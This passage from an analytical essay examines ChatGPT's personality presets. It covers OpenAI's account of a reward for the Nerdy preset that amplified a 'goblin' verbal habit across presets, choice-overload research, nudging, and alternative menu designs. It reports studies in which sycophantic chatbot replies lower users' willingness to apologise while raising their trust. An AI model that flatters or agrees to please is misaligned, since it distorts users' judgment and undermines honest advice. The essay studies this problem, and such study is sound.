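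With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a much bigger increase. This time the company found that mentions of creatures were concentrated in the Nerdy preset, which produced two thirds of all goblin mentions. Nerdy's instruction to be playful explained part of this. But goblin mentions had been rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in its training was amplifying the habit.

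OpenAI compared replies the model had produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same task that did not. The rule that scored replies for sounding nerdy stood out because it gave higher scores to the replies mentioning these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

OpenAI checked whether the habit had spread beyond Nerdy, the only preset with that reward, by tracking how often the creatures appeared during training with and without Nerdy's instruction. Both rates grew by nearly the same proportion, but the rates themselves could still be very different. For example, if "goblin" initially appeared in one reply in 100 under Nerdy and one in 8,000 elsewhere (both figures are invented), doubling both rates would raise them to one in 50 and one in 4,000. Most users would still rarely see the word, but they would see it twice as often as before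 because of a character they hadn't chosen.

Such a spread is possible because a model uses the same weights whether or not the instruction is there. Training that makes a phrase more likely in one situation can make it more likely in others. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop:

1. The reward favors playful replies, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model produces more goblins in its practice replies.
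3. Some of those replies become examples for later fine-tuning.
4. The fine-tuned model is even more likely to mention goblins.

When the company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and a surprising number that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but concluded that most of them were legitimate.

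OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI withdrew the preset. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the preset, even though it never offered Nerdy. OpenAI's employees noticed the mentions while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress them and published a command for users who wanted them back.

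This is OpenAI's own account, based on training data and usage records that outsiders can't inspect. The comparison of scores is direct evidence that the reward favored creatures. The evidence that the habit spread to other replies is weaker, because it rests on two rates rising together, and another part of the training could have raised both. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and it doesn't report having done so. Still, the company had little reason to invent an embarrassing story about its own training, and GPT-5.5's goblins are hard to explain if the habit had stayed inside the preset.

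The case shows only that training for one option altered ChatGPT's character for people who had chosen another option or none, and that withdrawing the option didn't immediately undo the change. The trait that spread was a harmless verbal habit. OpenAI doesn't report any change in the facts or advice ChatGPT gave or in its willingness to disagree, and such changes might spread less easily or not at all.

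This effect differs from poor coverage and steering because it changes how the presets behave, even if the list and everyone's choices stay the same. It also complicates the advice that people worried about accuracy should stay on Default. If OpenAI rewarded warmth only under Friendly, and that training made the model less willing to correct people, some of the change might carry over to Default and affect users who had avoided Friendly for that reason. Nobody seems to have tested this, but OpenAI could measure how often ChatGPT corrects false beliefs under Default before and after training the model for a new preset.

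## Whether a short fixed list serves users or steers them

OpenAI made its fullest public case for presets on 12 November 2025, when it expanded ChatGPT's menu from five options to eight. OpenAI said in its GPT-5.1 announcement that it had designed the options around "how people naturally steer the model". Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, including ChatGPT, explained the thinking behind the menu the same day in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*.

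Neither text sets out a formal argument, but together they amount to one with four premises:

1. The presets reflect the ways people already steer ChatGPT.
2. Many people prefer a few guided options to a lot of settings or a blank box.
3. People who see such a list pick a character that suits them.
4. Anyone whom no preset suits can use other controls, such as custom instructions.

Taken literally, the conclusion that the list widens choice hardly depends on the premises. Users kept custom instructions and got three more presets, so coverage could improve but was unlikely to get worse. The premises matter for the harder question of whether people end up with characters that suit them better. A user who would have written her own instructions, for example, might now settle for Candid even though it suits her less.

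### How people already steer ChatGPT

OpenAI hasn't published the data behind its claim that the presets match what people ask for. It doesn't say whether it looked at custom instructions, requests made during chats, or how often people picked each of the first four presets. These sources could easily show different preferences.

Users' requests would also partly reflect OpenAI's earlier decisions, because people ask for changes relative to the chatbot's current manner. A user who wants a warmth of 6 on a ten-point scale will ask for more warmth if the default is 4 and less if it is 8. Judging by their requests, the same people would seem to want more warmth in GPT-5's first week, before OpenAI made the default warmer, than a month earlier, when many of them were using GPT-4o.

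The first menu may also have shaped the data. If OpenAI counted how often people picked each of the first four presets, it was partly measuring their response to its own list. But Professional, Candid and Quirky weren't on that list, so the idea for them must have come from somewhere else.

Custom instructions from before August 2025 would be cleaner evidence, because their writers hadn't seen a list of presets. They would still reflect the defaults of the time, and they would leave out everyone who never wrote any.

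OpenAI's claim is broadly plausible, since the most common characters in the slider study resembled Friendly and Efficient. But a fixed list is a poor fit for another of the company's findings. According to Simo, most people sometimes want directness and sometimes empathy, and they want one assistant that adapts its tone to the conversation rather than "different personas or split personalities".

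If she is right, counting requests could be misleading. A user who asks for sympathy after a quarrel on Monday and for bare facts about a train on Tuesday would be counted once for Friendly and once for Efficient, even though that user doesn't want either personality all week.

### Jam, chocolates and seven presets

Simo concedes that eight personalities "still don't cover the full range of human diversity". She defends the short list by saying that many people prefer "simple, guided control". OpenAI hasn't published the research behind this claim either, but the claim fits the slider study, in which seven of the 60 participants asked for presets unprompted.

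The best-known evidence that people can have too many options comes from experiments that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. In one, they set up a grocery store tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. According to the review *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one, but only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. So about 2 of every 100 passers-by bought jam when there were 24 kinds, and 12 did when there were 6.

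In one experiment, people chose a chocolate from a selection of 6 or 30. Those with 30 options enjoyed choosing more, but found it more frustrating and were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale). Researchers call this pattern choice overload.

Later experiments often failed to find that having more options made things worse. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 people. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means that more options were worse. A repeat of the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket found practically no difference.

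Large effects in opposite directions can produce an average near zero. In an experiment by Alexander Chernev included in the meta-analysis, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. The longer list had an effect of 0.72 toward overload among people with no ideal chocolate in mind, and 0.36 in the other direction among those who had one. The simple average of the two is 0.18 toward overload.

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found a significant overall effect once they accounted for such differences. Overload was more likely when the decision was difficult, the options were complicated to compare, people were unsure what they wanted, or they mainly wanted to save effort. Many people who open ChatGPT's personality menu are probably unsure what they want and mainly want to save effort. They seem less likely to find the decision difficult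 or the options complicated to compare, since each preset has a one-line description and users can change their minds at any time.

This research gives OpenAI a reason not to show people 30 presets at once, but it is much weaker support for stopping at seven. In the meta-analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues, the small assortments averaged seven options and the large ones 34. ChatGPT's whole menu is therefore about as long as the lists that researchers expected not to overwhelm people. Few of the experiments tested anything in between. One compared 3 products with 10 and found overload, with an effect of 0.48, but it had only 69 participants.

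*Choosing from an Optimal Number of Options*, a laboratory study of tea, found that people thought a tea tasted better if they had chosen it themselves, but the effect was statistically significant only when they chose from nine teas, not from three or twelve. This single result about tea is not enough to justify designing a personality menu with about eight options.

For most users, who may never have chosen a personality, the more useful comparison is between a short list and no list. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* describes an experiment on mental health exercises. People offered 4 or 16 exercises seemed more likely to try one than people offered only one, and they were happier with their decision. Although chatbot presets differ from exercises, the result suggests that having some choice can help even when the list is short.

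A provider could also get the benefits of both a short and a long list by showing seven presets first and putting twenty more behind a link. Chernev's chocolate study suggests asking users what they want from a chatbot before showing them any presets, because people with an ideal in mind seem to cope better with a long list and get more out of it.

### What a pick reveals

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed working out what people prefer from what they choose, an approach economists call revealed preference. If a user picks Friendly from ChatGPT's list, her choice shows at most that she likes Friendly no less than the other six presets, as she understands them. It doesn't show how much she likes it, because a user whose ideal is almost identical to Friendly would make the same choice as a user who finds all seven presets irritating, but Friendly slightly less than the rest.

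OpenAI could tell these two users apart by asking how close the character comes to what they want and what they would change. Their behavior would also give some clues. For example, someone who picks Friendly and then writes three paragraphs of custom instructions to restrain it has not found a good match. The number of people who pick each preset is a poor measure of whether the list serves them, even if the menu did not steer their choices.

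A user can also like a character that serves her badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personal conflicts in three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's behavior. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed their behavior about as often as leading commercial models did, and the other disapproved of it.

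The table shows how average ratings differed between people who got endorsement and people who got criticism.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

In the real conflicts, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale after a single conversation. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

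People still rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusted the chatbot more. In the real-conflict experiment, they were also 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. This adds to the worry that people who keep the most pleasant preset will end up with the one that agrees with them most.

The evidence is indirect, because participants in these experiments each rated one kind of reply and never chose between two chatbots. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral version, so people may have disliked being criticized as much as they liked being endorsed. In the real conflicts, no one knew who was in the wrong, so some of the people who became less willing to apologize may not have owed an apology.

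One of the experiments also varied tone separately from content, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. This was the closest the study came to testing presets. Tone made no significant difference to whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends.

This suggests that a friendly manner doesn't by itself distort people's judgment of a quarrel, which is good news for OpenAI. But Efficient's dry tone won't protect a user who picks it because she wants an honest opinion if its replies are just as flattering. She might not notice the flattery, because participants often described the chatbot that had simply endorsed their behavior as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

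Simo accepts that people can want things that aren't good for them. She writes that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, and that this would be a bad idea. She argues that the best people in our lives adapt to us but also challenge us, and that AI should do the same. She says where to draw the line between the two is one of the central questions her company debates.

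Not everyone wants OpenAI to draw that line. One reader of her essay replied that they look for "consistency in my tools, pushback in humans", and that a chatbot's pushback can become paternalistic when they are trying to get something done. This preference seems reasonable for someone formatting a spreadsheet, but it is harder to accept for someone asking whether to cut off her sister, since she may have come to the chatbot for an outside opinion.

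A company could let users settle this themselves by publishing how agreeable each preset is, then asking them later whether they still want the one they picked. If a user knowingly keeps an agreeable character, that is much better evidence of what she wants than her first pick.

### Who uses the other controls

OpenAI offers custom instructions for users whom no preset suits, but these users have to know that the feature exists, know what to write, and get a chatbot that follows it. Simo admits that ChatGPT sometimes kept using em dashes after users had told it not to, or drifted away from the personality they had described. She says that GPT-5.1 keeps following the instructions over many turns.

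Better instruction-following doesn't help people who never open the settings. OpenAI addressed this in the same release by letting ChatGPT offer to save a preference when it detects a user asking for a certain tone. A user who keeps asking for shorter answers can save that preference without finding the settings page. But this only helps with preferences that users think to ask for. OpenAI hasn't published how many people see the offer, accept it or write custom instructions.

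The list may also lead fewer people to write their own. Suppose 100 users chose as shown below, with distances on the same invented scale as before, where lower is better.

| | Distance from the user's ideal | Users without a preset list | Users with a preset list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write custom instructions | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Pick a preset | 2 | none | 30 |
| Stay on Default | 4 | 90 | 65 |
| **Average distance** | | **3.7** | **3.25** |

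The list is good for users on average. It helps the 25 people who would otherwise have stayed on Default, and 65 notice no difference. But five people who would have written instructions pick a preset because it is easier, and get a character further from what they want. The list steers these five, because they could still have written the instructions.

Those five may not mind, since it is often sensible to accept a slightly worse character to save ten minutes. The list may also give other people ideas for their own instructions, and only real figures could show which effect is larger.

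### No neutral menu

OpenAI may be unable to offer the neutral menu that someone who objects to steering might want. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that there is usually no such thing. They imagine the director of a city's school cafeterias, who discovers that the order of the dishes affects what children take. Some dish has to come first, so she has to choose an order. She could favor the healthy dishes, favor the profitable ones or arrange everything at random. She could also try to give the children what they would choose on their own, but if their choices depend on the order, it isn't clear what that would be.

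A personality menu also can't avoid influencing users, because some character has to answer the first message, some preset has to be at the top of the list, and each preset needs a name. Removing the list wouldn't end this influence, since nearly everyone except people who are good at writing instructions would be left with the default. So steering users isn't a sufficient objection to a menu.

This argument shows only that some influence is unavoidable, and companies still choose what form it takes. OpenAI had to call its plain-spoken preset something, but it didn't have to replace "Robot" with a name that hides how cold the preset is. xAI had to put some companion first, but it didn't have to reward users who kept up a streak with clothing for the character.

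Three features would still make a menu objectionable. One is a hidden aim. Thaler and Sunstein test for this with a question borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, whether those in charge would be willing to defend their policy in public. OpenAI could comfortably tell users that it made Default the default because most people liked it in tests, but would be less comfortable saying, if it were true, that Default keeps people talking longer. There is no evidence that OpenAI arranges its presets to do that, and Simo says the company wants to favor long-term value over short-term satisfaction. But because the research is unpublished, users can't check her claim.

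Ghosh and colleagues warn that an interface with several voices, all built to nudge the user toward one conclusion, would manipulate people more subtly than a single voice does. A menu with seven tones and one set of opinions would be manipulative if the company presented the seven as independent points of view, but not if it said that only the tone varies.

The second feature is a hidden effect. A user who picks a preset for its warm tone hasn't agreed to a chatbot that corrects her less often, even if OpenAI meant no harm and didn't know about the change.

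The third is difficulty switching. Thaler and Sunstein count something as a nudge only if people can avoid it easily and cheaply. ChatGPT's dropdown meets this test because a user can undo her choice in seconds. Companion apps do much worse because someone who leaves a character after three months can lose a shared history. Easy switching also helps less when the menu has no better option, so poor coverage can make steering more serious. A user nudged toward Friendly loses little if Candid is a good alternative, because she can switch as soon as she notices the mistake.

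Thaler and Sunstein's standard for a good nudge is that it makes people better off as judged by themselves. The economist Robert Sugden raises a deeper objection, that people often have no settled preferences behind their choices for a planner to consult. That may well be true of people choosing a chatbot's personality. Someone who has never thought about sarcasm doesn't have a hidden opinion of the Cynical preset that a better menu would uncover. She may come to like or dislike it depending on which preset she tries first.

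If preferences form through use, it makes little sense to ask whether the menu distorted them. Sugden proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people instead. By that standard, a preset menu should offer a wide range of characters, describe them honestly and make switching easy, regardless of which ones users pick. The range of characters and the ease of switching would matter more than whether the menu steers users. Hidden effects would still matter, because users can't make good use of an opportunity that the company has described wrongly.

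### Other ways to choose a character

A fixed list is only one way to let people choose. The table compares it with five alternatives.

| Design | What the user has to do | Characters she can reach | What could still steer her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed presets | Pick one | Those on the list | The default, names and other options |
| Editable presets | Pick one, then change its text | Nearly any she can describe | The wording she starts from |
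| Sliders | Set each trait | Any mix of the traits provided | Which traits get a slider, and where each one starts |
| Free text | Describe a character | Nearly any she can describe | The default, and any examples she has seen |
| Samples side by side | Compare replies and pick one | Those in the comparison | Which question the samples answer |
| Automatic adaptation | Nothing | Those the system tries | Whatever the system learns from |

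No published study seems to have compared all of these designs. A provider could randomly assign new users to the designs and ask them a month later how closely their character matched what they wanted. It should also test how often the characters correct a user who is wrong, because judging by satisfaction alone would favor the design that produced the most agreeable characters.

Editable presets would be the smallest change to ChatGPT. Selecting Candid would open its instruction in a text box, and the grant applicant who wanted severe criticism without encouragement could delete the words about encouragement. Users would see what they were choosing and could follow OpenAI's wording or write their own. Most would probably keep nearly all of it, just as people who start from a number tend to adjust too little. The text also wouldn't show anything that came from training, so nobody reading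 Nerdy's instruction would have found the goblins. OpenAI might not want competitors to read its instructions, but it has already published four similar ones for developers.

Sliders can offer far more characters than a short fixed list without asking people to write anything. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (Wampfler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a talking Albert Einstein whose personality visitors adjust with five physical sliders for vibrancy, conscientiousness, decency, artificiality and neuroticism. Each slider has five positions, which gives 3,125 combinations. This need not cause choice overload, because a visitor makes only five small decisions and hears the result.

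The Einstein system also has an unusual second step, which rewrites each reply to fit the slider settings. In principle this keeps the facts and advice separate from the tone, which an instruction in the system prompt doesn't do. The rewrite could still drop a warning or make a guess sound certain, so a company would have to compare the two versions. Sliders also limit people to the traits that designers thought of. For example, users can't set Einstein's five sliders to get a character that states its doubts first.

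Free text has no such limit and is the best option for people who know what they want, but it takes the most effort for everyone else. Many users would leave the box empty, so if a provider offered only free text, those users would get the default personality.

Side-by-side samples would help users who can't tell from a name what a personality is like. ChatGPT could answer the user's own question in four unlabeled styles and reveal the names only after the user picked one, so that a name like Cynical or Efficient wouldn't affect the choice. Party-based role-playing games typically give players three to five active characters, so if Ghosh and colleagues are right to take games as a guide, four styles is about what people can handle.

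Users might choose a character based on one pleasant reply. If the question were about a quarrel, the sample reply that took the user's side would have an advantage. The provider could reduce this problem by including a second question that contains a mistake, so users could see which characters point it out.

Ghosh and colleagues also ask who should choose the personas in their proposed display, which might include a skeptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher. Users who assemble their own group may include only personas whose disagreement they find comfortable. If the company decides, the group reflects its judgment of which views are relevant. Communities of players work out which roles a game needs, but chatbot users don't yet have an equivalent. The same question applies to an ordinary preset list, where OpenAI currently makes the choice alone.

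Automatic adaptation comes closest to what Simo says most people want. Her example is a ChatGPT that shows more empathy when discussing health or relationships and is more direct when helping with search or copywriting. Automatic adaptation would help people who never open the settings and those who want sympathy one day and train times the next.

How well an adaptive personality served users would depend on what it adapted to. A company could publish a rule based on the topic, such as "more empathy for health questions", and users could object to it. A nurse who wants a dosage quickly would have good reason to object. A system that learns from each person's reactions is harder to check. If it counts high ratings or frequent visits as success, the results from Cheng and colleagues suggest it would learn to agree with people. It would also need to remember each user, and Simo notes that some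 users turn memory off and delete every chat.

If a chatbot adapts silently, a user might never find out that it has become more agreeable, and she would have no setting to change back. ChatGPT's offers during a conversation avoid this, at least for the changes they cover, because ChatGPT tells her that she seems to want a different tone and she can say no.
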